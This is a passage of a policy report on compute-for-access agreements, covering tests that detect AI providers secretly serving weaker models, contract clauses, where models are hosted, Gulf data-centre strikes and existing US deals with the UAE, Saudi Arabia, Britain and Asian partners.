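A provider could quietly break its promise by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy, or by limiting how much the model reasons. Researchers have built tests for all three, mostly to catch cheating by companies that resell access. The tester sends questions and examines the answers, without access to the machines.

A completely different model is the easiest substitute to detect. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks the suspect service and the official one for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows, then compares their answers. A model often gives the same answer every time, even when it is wrong, and other models are less likely to give that answer. The test caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper model or one in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. In simulations where only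 15% of requests went to the substitute, an extended version that questions the service twice detected the fraud 95% of the time. One test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents once the tester has collected the official answers.

A host country can't use the official service as a benchmark, because that service is what it needs to check. If the guarantee promises parity with American users, an auditor can buy access through an ordinary American account and compare the two services. That would reveal whether foreigners were getting a weaker model. The comparison would miss a model weakened for everyone, but a parity clause doesn't forbid that.

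Compressed copies are harder to catch. A provider can store a model's weights less precisely, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of their compressed copies. The software was right about half the time, no better than guessing. An earlier study had used the same method to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) had more success with a very small model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. When a tenth of the answers came from the compressed copy, about 72 questions of the right kind were enough to detect it, but using another kind of question did not work reliably.

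Zhang and colleagues test for missing reasoning by sending the same problem twice, in random order, once at the high effort the customer has paid for and once at low effort. If the seller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. The high-effort answer would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the customer is getting extra reasoning. On a service they controlled, every honest seller passed, as did 3.7% of the dishonest ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed for at least one model.

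The method worked on 20 of the 27 models they tried, and the exceptions included some of the strongest. GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest problem of every type even at low effort, so there was no difference between effort levels to measure. A test of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost more than $10. They consider that too much for an ordinary user, but a government could easily pay it. The method could also miss a seller that reduced "maximum" effort to "high", because "high" would still do better than "low", so a careful auditor would compare neighbouring levels.

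A failed test would not settle a dispute, because honest providers choose different settings, and these can change a model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several, such as how much randomness the model uses and what hidden instructions it receives. Accuracy can also change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at low effort varied between 71% and 87% on four dates, with no reseller interfering. The contract should therefore specify the test and how large a difference counts as a failure, and give the provider a chance to explain. The questions must be new each time and come from ordinary users' accounts. Otherwise, as Cai and colleagues warn, a dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

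Users can time the service themselves and notice when it is slow, but only the provider's records show whether chips are short or have gone to other customers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave customers an independent auditor's report on its security once a year on request, and a guarantee could require a similar report on how the provider allocates its chips. For checking the model itself, Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer, but the provider has to install it.

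### A model clause and three cases

A short version of the guarantee might read as follows, with annexes listing the eligible users, the reserved capacity and the tasks used to measure cost.

> The Provider will offer Eligible Users every model it supplies to any private customer in the United States, on the same day, with the same functions and at the price American customers of similar size pay. If it limits a model to approved customers, it will apply the same criteria to Eligible Users. The Provider will run the best of these models on the Reserved Capacity. In a shortage, it will reduce its own training and its unreserved sales first. The cost of the Agreed Tasks will rise by no more than 25% a year. The Provider will give twelve months' notice before ending service, and will let an independent auditor inspect how it allocates chips. If a breach lasts 30 days, the Host may run another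 company's models on the Reserved Capacity, and the Provider will pay the extra cost.

**A new model reaches foreign users 60 days late.** If American firms have had the model all that time, the provider has broken its promise from the first day. The delay could matter a good deal, since a newer version replaced Fable 5 within about five months, and 60 days is more than a third of that. The host can bring in a rival's model only after 30 days, and this helps only if a rival has one that is as good. A refund would not help much, since nobody has yet paid for the missing model. If only the American government had the model during those 60 days, the provider has not broken its promise. If the government ordered the delay, the host probably has no claim.

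**A chip shortage halves supply.** Suppose a provider has 1,000 units of computing capacity and uses 400 for training, 300 for reserved customers and 300 for everyone else. The host has 30 of the reserved units. When the total falls to 500, the provider can keep all 300 reserved units running by cutting training and other sales from 700 units to 200. The host keeps its 30 units, whereas equal cuts for everyone would have left it with 15. Any of the host's users who relied on unreserved service would still lose most of it.

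The clause works less well if the provider has sold too many reservations. With 600 units reserved and only 500 available, the host would get 25 of its 30 units even if the provider stopped all training. A ban on overselling would help, and so would reserving particular chips in a particular building, if the hyperscaler signs too. The provider would also be tempted to cheat, because complying would slow down its next model while its rivals might be training theirs. Without the auditor, the host would have trouble detecting this.

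**The price doubles.** Suppose the host's users spend $100 million a year on compute, and the market price doubles and stays there, so the same compute costs $200 million. Parity doesn't lower their bill, because Americans pay double too. The 25% limit on annual increases holds it to $125 million in the first year, $156 million in the second and $195 million in the third. They pay the full $200 million from the fourth year. The limit saves them about $123 million in total and gives them three years to adjust or find another provider. In the Carnegie model, a year saved is worth $543 million, more than four times that amount, so the gain could cover the cost of the limit if the site's owner shared it with the provider.

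The price limit covers only the listed tasks. As models improve, users will want them for other work, and the provider can charge the market price for that. The standard limit on damages would weaken the guarantee further. OpenAI's version limits damages to the fees from the twelve months before the breach, which here would be $100 million. A provider that ignored the price limit and charged the full price would collect $123 million more than the contract allowed and owe at most $100 million in damages, so the guarantee needs its own, higher limit on damages.

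## Where the model runs and what local hosting changes

An access guarantee can reserve capacity in the United States, in an American company's data centre in the host country, or in a building that the host's government guards. The host could also ask for a copy of the weights, which it or a trustee would keep for emergencies. Running a model locally can shorten the wait for an answer and keep data under the host's law. Whether it also protects the host against a cut-off depends on who holds the weights and the digital keys that unlock them.

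### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights and keys | Who can stop the service | How updates arrive | What the host has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access to American data centres | The provider | The provider, the hyperscaler, or the American government by ordering either to stop | At once, on the provider's servers | Nothing |
| American-run data centre in the host country | Encrypted weights are on site; the provider holds the keys | The same three, and the host by cutting the power | At once, over the network | Chips on its soil, but no usable model |
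| Secured government facility | Weights are on site; the provider may issue keys that expire | The host at once; the provider when the keys expire | On a physical drive, every few weeks or months | An ageing model, until the keys expire |
| Deposited weights | The host or a trustee, perhaps with a divided key | The host, once it can unlock them | The provider replaces the deposit | An ageing model, if the host has chips to run it |

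If the model moved from Virginia to an American-run data centre near Warsaw, the Polish government could stop the machines by cutting their power, but it still couldn't make them run the model. The provider could also use those machines to serve customers in Berlin or Boston, so the contract would still have to reserve them for Polish users.

An American order could also apply to the Warsaw site. RUSI reports that the June 2026 order to Anthropic covered access by foreign nationals. An order based on the user's nationality applies to a Polish official wherever the server is.

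The Polish defence ministry might prefer to run the model in its own building with no internet connection. The provider couldn't shut the model down remotely, but it could issue keys that expire after, say, 90 days and refuse to renew them. It would also be unable to see how the ministry used the model, so it would probably ask for inspections or offer only models it considered less dangerous.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan (2025) proposes another kind of secured site for Australia, a remote one for frontier compute, protected to American standards. Her precedent is Pine Gap, a top-secret facility in the Australian outback that Australia and the United States established by treaty in 1966. Australians and Americans both work there, but the treaty put the American government in charge of running it. A data centre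 on those terms would reassure Washington, but Australia would remain just as dependent on the United States.

Depositing the weights would give the host the most independence. Software buyers sometimes have a trustee hold a program's source code in a similar way, in case the seller goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the deposit would also have to include the software that runs it, and the host would need enough suitable chips available. The provider could encrypt the deposit and split the key among itself, the host and a trustee, so that any two of them could unlock it. The host could not open it alone, but could do so with the trustee's help if the provider broke its promise. An American trustee would have to obey an American order, so the host would want one from another country. Washington would be most likely to forbid this arrangement because it could not give that trustee orders.

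### How a provider keeps control of a model abroad

A provider can send its weights abroad without letting anyone there read them. It encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file, but keeps the key needed to read it. When a machine in the foreign data centre needs to run the model, its chip sends the provider a report identifying itself and the software it has loaded. The chip signs this report with a secret number that the manufacturer put into it at the factory, so another computer can't easily forge the signature. The provider checks the report, a process called remote attestation. If the report is as expected, the provider releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in protected memory that the data centre's operator can't read.

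The provider can make the machine repeat the check every day. If the provider stops replying, the machine can't renew its key and the model stops running. If the host's police then took over the building, they would find the chips and the encrypted file, and switching off the power would erase any unlocked copy from the chips' memory. The host could run an open-weight model on the chips, provided they didn't need the owner's permission to start, but it couldn't use the provider's model.

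This protection has limits. Someone with plenty of time to take a machine apart may find a way to read its memory, so it still matters who guards the building. A thief could also steal the key from the provider's offices. Encryption also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival anywhere with internet access trains its own model on a better model's answers.

Attestation alone doesn't reveal where a chip is, which matters to a government that fears smuggling. To check the location, a trusted server could send the chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. Egan recommends building location checks into AI chips, though in 2025 she thought the technology needed more development and testing first.

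The same kind of hardware can protect the host's secrets. Egan wants the United States to promote computing methods that hide a foreign customer's data even from the American company running the machines. That would answer a common objection to American cloud services, but it wouldn't keep the service running. Hiding the data might also make it hard for providers to review prompts for misuse.

### How soon an isolated copy falls behind

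A copy of the best model matches the frontier on the day it arrives and falls further behind with each release. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, puts the current lag behind the frontier at about four months and says Leicht expects it to grow. If the best open-weight models trail by that much, the host of an isolated copy could do as well by downloading one of them about four months after the copy arrives. A secured facility that receives the newest model every three months would trail by about six weeks on average.

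How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the work. Leicht told Reed (2026) that it may matter little in industrial research if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market. It would matter more if automation shortened that time, because the leader would also begin each later round of improvement sooner. An isolated copy is therefore better suited to a ministry that wants to summarise secret documents than to one that has to find software flaws before attackers do.

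### Why Washington is wary of foreign sites

In its August 2026 paper, Brookings asks which AI work the United States can let companies place in which countries, and under what conditions. It leaves the answer to a series of papers planned for the following nine months but describes the dangers.

In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer, an AI news site, that companies should expect weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, said one reason is that the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft there. Brookings adds that an intruder might prefer to stay hidden and watch or alter what the system does. It considers the danger greatest at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run inference for the developer's own research. A site that only serves customers still needs the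 weights, but not the training data or unreleased models, so a spy would find less there.

China could also benefit without stealing a model. Transformer describes fears that Gulf states would pass chips on to China, rent computing to Chinese customers over the internet, or train models and send them there. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are far easier for a person to smuggle out than Cerebras's WSE-3. No chips go missing when computing is rented, so only checks on customers would catch it. A host's promises may not be enough either. The Emirati company G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments, but Egan cites reports that they went to another fund controlled by the same sheikh.

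The US government worries about host countries' laws, even in friendly countries, because a court or intelligence service could order a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings also compares dependence on foreign data centres with dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. It considers data centres unlikely to become as concentrated, but the United States might have to promise to defend host countries if companies put many training clusters in a few of them. Inference sites create less of this dependence because a provider can serve its customers from many buildings.

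A year earlier, Egan had proposed that the United States keep control of the most capable compute and keep frontier training at home or with its closest allies. American companies would supply "subfrontier" compute, meaning smaller amounts, to other partners. For joint frontier projects, the United States would rely only on Australia and Britain.

Her proposal limits where the largest clusters can be located, which leaves more room for a compute-for-access deal than it may seem. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but a much smaller site can run the finished model for customers. A 100-megawatt data centre in Germany or South Korea could count as subfrontier compute and still serve a frontier model, if the provider were willing to send the model's weights there and the US government allowed it.

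### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Banking and payment services failed, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls the strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure and expects others to follow Iran's example.

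Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). On 21 July Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again, saying it did so because the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. The United States in turn attacked an Iranian data centre. A data centre can serve military and civilian users at the same time, so a host that runs its defence and hospital systems in the same building makes the hospitals' service part of a military target.

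In September AWS gave up on restoring what remained in Bahrain and at one of its UAE sites, though it was still working on two others in the UAE. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as saying most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Cloud companies divide a region into separate sites so that if one fails, the others keep running. But according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain hit several sites at once and went beyond what the design could withstand, so customers who had kept their data only there lost it.

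A host that wants a local site for data protection should therefore consider where its backups are. A law that keeps all data inside a small country can leave every copy within range of the same missiles. An access guarantee that reserves chips in only one building has a similar weakness, because the provider can't honor it if the building is destroyed. The contract should require the provider to supply the same capacity from another country within days, and should specify who pays for it.

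Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June how the war might affect the value of a new 100-megawatt site in the UAE. In their model, if there were no war, such a site would be worth 3.5% more than an American one.

| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in construction | Six months | One year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
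| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

If an American site is worth about $10 billion, the short war would cost the UAE site roughly $520 million and the long one $1.1 billion. About half of the larger loss would come from delay, judging by what a lost year costs in the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues may assume too low an insurance rate in their long-war case. They cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, which is five times the rate they assume. Prices may have fallen since, and an owner need not insure the whole site. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers aren't comfortable taking on certain risks.

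Strengthening the buildings offers limited protection. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues) quotes a company that sells blast-proof panels, which says that walls and protection for the servers add 5–7% to the cost. An insurer told CNN that data centres are in effect giant warehouses, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. Brookings doubts that even air defences would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, which could attack the power supply instead of the building.

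The assumed delays, however, may be too pessimistic for some projects. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) rejected the view that the March strikes had ended the region's ambitions, and construction since then supports this position. G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished the first two buildings of the large UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

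Finding customers may be harder. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE data centre on that campus. OpenAI was expected to take one of the campus's five gigawatts but had signed no lease by September, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI told Fattah and colleagues that it was making good progress in the UAE. Winston Ma, an AI investor, warned them that without long commitments from Western hyperscalers, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". A host in that position would have paid for the building but have little to bargain with.

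### Security conditions for the host

A host would probably have to accept conditions like those in the rescinded American export rule of January 2025, which Egan treats as a baseline for security in the UAE. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains, cloud companies in many countries had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains to qualify for a general authorisation under the rule. They also had to track advanced chips and closed model weights and report their locations regularly.

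Egan would add strong protection against hackers and intruders, identity checks on everyone who rents computing, and measures to show that no chips have gone to China. The American government might also want to inspect the site and get written security commitments from the host government, which Transformer mentioned as possibilities in 2024. The hyperscaler would do most of the daily work, such as counting chips and screening customers, and the provider would guard the keys. The host government would have to protect the site, help vet staff and admit inspectors.

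To address Brookings' concern about foreign law, the host might also have to promise not to use its courts or intelligence services to obtain the weights or interfere with the model. This would reduce the influence that hosting is supposed to bring. The host could try to keep the right to inspect energy use, chip allocation and safety records, since this doesn't require seeing the weights. It should also insist that customer checks don't let the American operator read data from the host's ministries.

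Conditions for a close ally might be lighter than those for a Gulf state. Fattah and colleagues report that the Trump administration eased its export rules for the UAE in 2026 so that G42 and certain other companies could buy advanced chips without seeking permission each time. In return for accepting inspections, an ally could ask for a similar standing permission that also covers model weights and updates. Without it, if Washington required a licence for each new model, the local data centre could be left running an old one while the application was pending.

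## What existing agreements exchange and promise

The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and since July 2026 it has had standing permission to receive advanced chips. But neither that permission nor any other agreement described here guarantees a partner continued use of frontier models. Most of the agreements exchange money and political alignment for chips, investment or lower tariffs. OpenAI came closest to promising access to models when it announced that the UAE would have ChatGPT nationwide.

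### What the UAE gave

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE signed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology.

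The $1.4 trillion pledge is broader, covering AI, chips, energy and manufacturing over ten years. It averages $140 billion a year, four times the $35 billion the UAE had directly invested in the United States in total by 2023, according to the same fact sheet. The data-centre commitment is easier to check, although the governments' public summaries include no timetable for it.

The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). G42, the AI company that leads the Emirati side, had already accepted restrictions in April 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes an accompanying assurance agreement that sets "binding standards" for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible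 AI. These standards protect American technology held by the UAE, but not the UAE's access to it.

G42 is also testing a system that lets American partners see, in real time, who is using the company's American chips. The system uses cryptography to track each job run on them. Few allies have offered Washington this much visibility, and some would find it hard to accept for a data centre that their own ministries use.

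### What the United States gave

The most visible American contribution was support for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centres. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". It also says the campus would be a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres. An Emirati hospital could buy computing power from one of these companies, but the statement does not promise it priority over a customer in Mumbai.

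The other part of the agreement covered chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that, according to Reuters sources, the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Carnegie model's figures imply about 38,000 chips for every 100 megawatts, so a year's quota would fill roughly 1.3 gigawatts, and filling the whole campus would take about four years. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department gave a figure for chip imports when announcing the agreement.

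The first permissions were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 itself of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 90 megawatts at the Carnegie density. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* welcomed the decision. Microsoft had separately obtained licences for its own Emirati data centres. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived.

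Diplomacy also moved slowly. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) said the governments would set up a working group within 30 days. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that the group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the framework. At the meeting, the United States called its commitments "ironclad". They included continued access to chips as long as the UAE could show that it met the security conditions. This was a strong assurance of supply, but it covered only chips, and the United States would judge whether the UAE had met the conditions.

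### The chip rule of July 2026

The Commerce Department rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July, made part of that assurance law. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, though Amazon and Google, two of the hyperscalers it rents from, are. Emirati state-owned corporations do not count as part of the government under the rule. Other companies in the UAE can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

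Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the buyer, the final recipient and every end user must all be on the list. Other restrictions on particular users and uses still apply.

G42 and Core42's permission expires automatically on 6 April 2027, nine months after it began, unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not define that phrase. If G42 had an American parent or headquarters, it would come more firmly under American law, so the UAE might keep its chips by giving the U.S. government more power over its main AI company. Emirati agencies and the eight American companies face no such deadline.

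The rule covers chips, servers and their related software and technology. It doesn't give anyone the right to use an AI model. The Commerce Department issued the rule without asking for public comment and could amend it the same way.

The Commerce Department's reasons for the permission went beyond data centres. They included the UAE's status as a defence partner, its investment in the United States and its support for American operations against Iran. An ally that offers only a well-connected building site therefore has less to trade.

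### What had been built by December 2026

G42's subsidiary Khazna broke ground in May 2025 and finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts in 19 months, which is consistent with the Carnegie estimate of 22 months to the first running chips. The UAE Embassy's figure of 500 megawatts for 2026 was too high. Telecompaper reports that Khazna is preparing the next phase, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj 2026) reports that the company is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in another emirate, Ajman.

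The remaining four gigawatts may not be built as planned. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project because of the Iranian attacks. The UAE would probably spread later data centres around the country and was considering putting some underground, with the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first gigawatt costs about $30 billion. Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the project's price or timetable.

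### ChatGPT for a whole country

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* sets out a one-gigawatt cluster on the campus, to be built with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate, a data-centre programme in the United States. OpenAI added that the UAE would become "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide". The company clarified that this meant nationwide access, not free personal subscriptions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. Some readers had taken it to mean a free premium subscription for every resident.

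The announcement is a very weak guarantee of access. It names a product but not a model, and it sets no price, capacity or duration. OpenAI could release a new model to American users 60 days before Emirati users, or halve Emirati users' limits during a chip shortage, without breaking any commitment in the announcement. The companies' private contracts may be more exact, but a ministry or hospital that isn't a party to them would have trouble relying on them.

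Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. That statement does not reserve any of the capacity for Emirati users.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia made a similar exchange through HUMAIN, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. That month the kingdom pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). In November it raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion, and the Commerce Department gave HUMAIN the same chip allowance as G42, with security and reporting conditions. HUMAIN and xAI also announced a 500-megawatt data centre and the nationwide use of xAI's Grok models. Like OpenAI in the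 UAE, xAI offered its product to the whole country but did not promise which model it would supply or for how long.

Qatar may import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028, according to iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026). A third would go to Qai, a Qatari AI company, and the rest to American-run data centres. This division suits Washington because American companies would control most of the chips, but Qatar would have to negotiate separately to use those companies' models.

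### Britain's stalled deal

Britain has no comparable fund to offer, and its agreement is mostly about cooperation. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal. It covers AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technologies and other fields, and provides for a ministerial working group within six months, according to techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). On AI, the two governments planned to do joint research, align their policies, develop standards together and promote exports of data centres and models. Export promotion may help an American company win a British customer, but it doesn't oblige the company to keep supplying that customer.

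The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* also has the form of a political understanding. It calls the two governments "Participants", the word British officials use in non-binding documents, rather than "Parties", the word a treaty would use.

The deal was due to take effect alongside progress on a wider economic agreement, but the United States suspended it in December 2025, complaining that Britain had conceded too little on trade. The disputes concerned food standards, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Talks restarted in February 2026. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the revival was still only partial by late October,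 and the tax and the online safety rules remained unresolved. The United States was by then threatening 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

A British compute-for-access deal that needed US endorsement could fail in the same way. Britain might deliver the site, the permit and the grid connection on time and still lose US support over a tax on search engines. A private contract with a provider would avoid that risk, but it would not have the US government's backing.

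American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the memorandum, mostly in AI infrastructure. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of this. The investments were company plans that neither government guaranteed. Two of the best-known projects have since had setbacks. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, and Microsoft left Nscale's supercomputer site in October.

The wording of Stargate UK committed OpenAI to little. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI promised that the project "ensures" its models "can run on local computing power" for uses where the computer's location matters legally, such as critical public services, finance and national security. But OpenAI committed only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips at first, so it could pause without breaking that commitment.

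### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan and South Korea signed technology memoranda with the United States on consecutive days in late October 2025. Both cover AI alongside fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology, and commit the governments to cooperate on AI policy and promote exports of their AI technology. The memoranda treat the two countries as fellow suppliers, which is reasonable because South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory and Japan makes essential chipmaking materials and equipment. Neither memorandum promises Japanese or Korean users access to American models.

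Japan and South Korea make their larger contribution to American AI through trade agreements. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, and Washington lowered the tariffs it had threatened to charge them. The Korean money includes $150 billion for shipbuilding. The remaining $200 billion, and all of Japan's money, can go to a list of strategic industries that includes energy, semiconductors and AI. The American president chooses the projects. The two sides share the returns equally until the investor has recovered its money with interest, and then the United States takes 90%.

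One of the first projects under the Japanese pledge, announced in February 2026, was a $33 billion gas power station in Ohio, intended largely for AI data centres. Its capacity would be 9.2 gigawatts, almost twice that planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Japan would be financing the power that American AI companies lack, on a scale that few hosts could match at home. In return, the published terms give Japan a financial return and lower tariffs, but no right to use the companies' models.

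Neither investment memorandum is legally binding. The United States can still raise tariffs if Japan or South Korea fails to pay, but neither country has an equivalent penalty if an American company stops serving it. Either government could have asked for access in exchange for choosing AI projects, and might still do so as it negotiates each one.

In August 2025, the European Union made a smaller and more specific offer. It said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt security rules like those of the United States. In return, the United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those rules were in place.

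India's agreements are less developed. In February 2025 the Indian and American leaders promised to work together on data centres and access to computing power and processors for AI, and to draw up a plan for American AI infrastructure in India. A year later, in a framework for an interim trade agreement, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre goods. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including technology products. Neither document mentions a right to use Claude or GPT.

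Several of these countries have also joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The UAE signed the initiative's declaration in January 2026, and Germany and the European Union joined in June. Membership may help a country be seen as a trusted partner when Washington decides what access each country gets, but it is not a supply contract.

### OpenAI's partnerships with countries

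OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, saying that many governments had asked for help to build their own versions of Stargate (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help partner countries build data centres and to adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, the countries would invest in the global Stargate network. The outline was already close to a compute-for-access deal. OpenAI planned to reach ten agreements in the first phase and to coordinate them with the American government.

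Later partnerships have taken different forms. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix agreed in October 2025 to expand production of memory chips for Stargate, and OpenAI agreed to consider data centres there. In India, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would take 100 megawatts of data centre capacity from the Tata group and might expand this to one gigawatt. In Germany, OpenAI is working with the software company SAP to offer its models to public bodies through a cloud service run in the country, initially with about 4,000 chips.

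South Korea has the strongest bargaining position of the three. Only a handful of companies make advanced memory, so OpenAI could find another site for a 100-megawatt data centre more easily than another memory supplier. But Samsung and SK Hynix sell memory for money, and their agreement with OpenAI doesn't automatically give a Korean hospital priority access during a shortage. The Korean government would have to persuade the companies to use their bargaining power for the whole country, even though they might lose sales.

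OpenAI wants these partners' money and customers, so it has good reason to treat them well, but these announcements contain very few commitments that a partner could enforce. The company has more often promised to build or explore something than to keep its best models available in a shortage.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration also wants to sell AI abroad in ready-made packages. An executive order in July 2025 created the programme, and from April to June 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to apply. Each group, or consortium, has to supply everything from the chips to the finished applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) lists the layers:

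- chips, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines
- AI models
- cybersecurity
- applications for particular industries

At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. Foreign companies can join if they have no ties to China or other countries of concern, but they can lead on hardware, infrastructure or models only by exception and only in their home market. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, which might supply the models in a package for France while American companies supply the layers underneath. No consortium may use Chinese open-weight models.

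The Commerce Department received 78 applications and has broad discretion in choosing among them, because the call for proposals set no clear scoring criteria beyond the national interest. The chosen consortia become eligible for government finance, preferential export licensing and diplomatic help in finding customers.

The finance available is modest compared with the industry's own spending. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the two likely lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, have about $305 billion between them over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. That has to cover all their work, including mines and power stations. American hyperscalers were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. The money could still matter to a country that pays high interest rates, because a loan guarantee from the Export-Import Bank lowers the buyer's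 borrowing costs.

A richer ally might gain more from preferential licensing. Judging by the Carnegie estimates of delay, it could be very valuable if it shortened the wait for chips by several months. But it helps the exporter at the time of sale, and doesn't assure the buyer that the licence will remain valid or that the exporter will be allowed to send the next model.

Political risk insurance has the same imbalance. The Development Finance Corporation can insure investors against expropriation, currency problems and war in the host country, so an American company that built a data centre abroad could insure against the host government seizing it. The programme, as IFP and GPPi describe it, does not insure the host against the American government ending the service.

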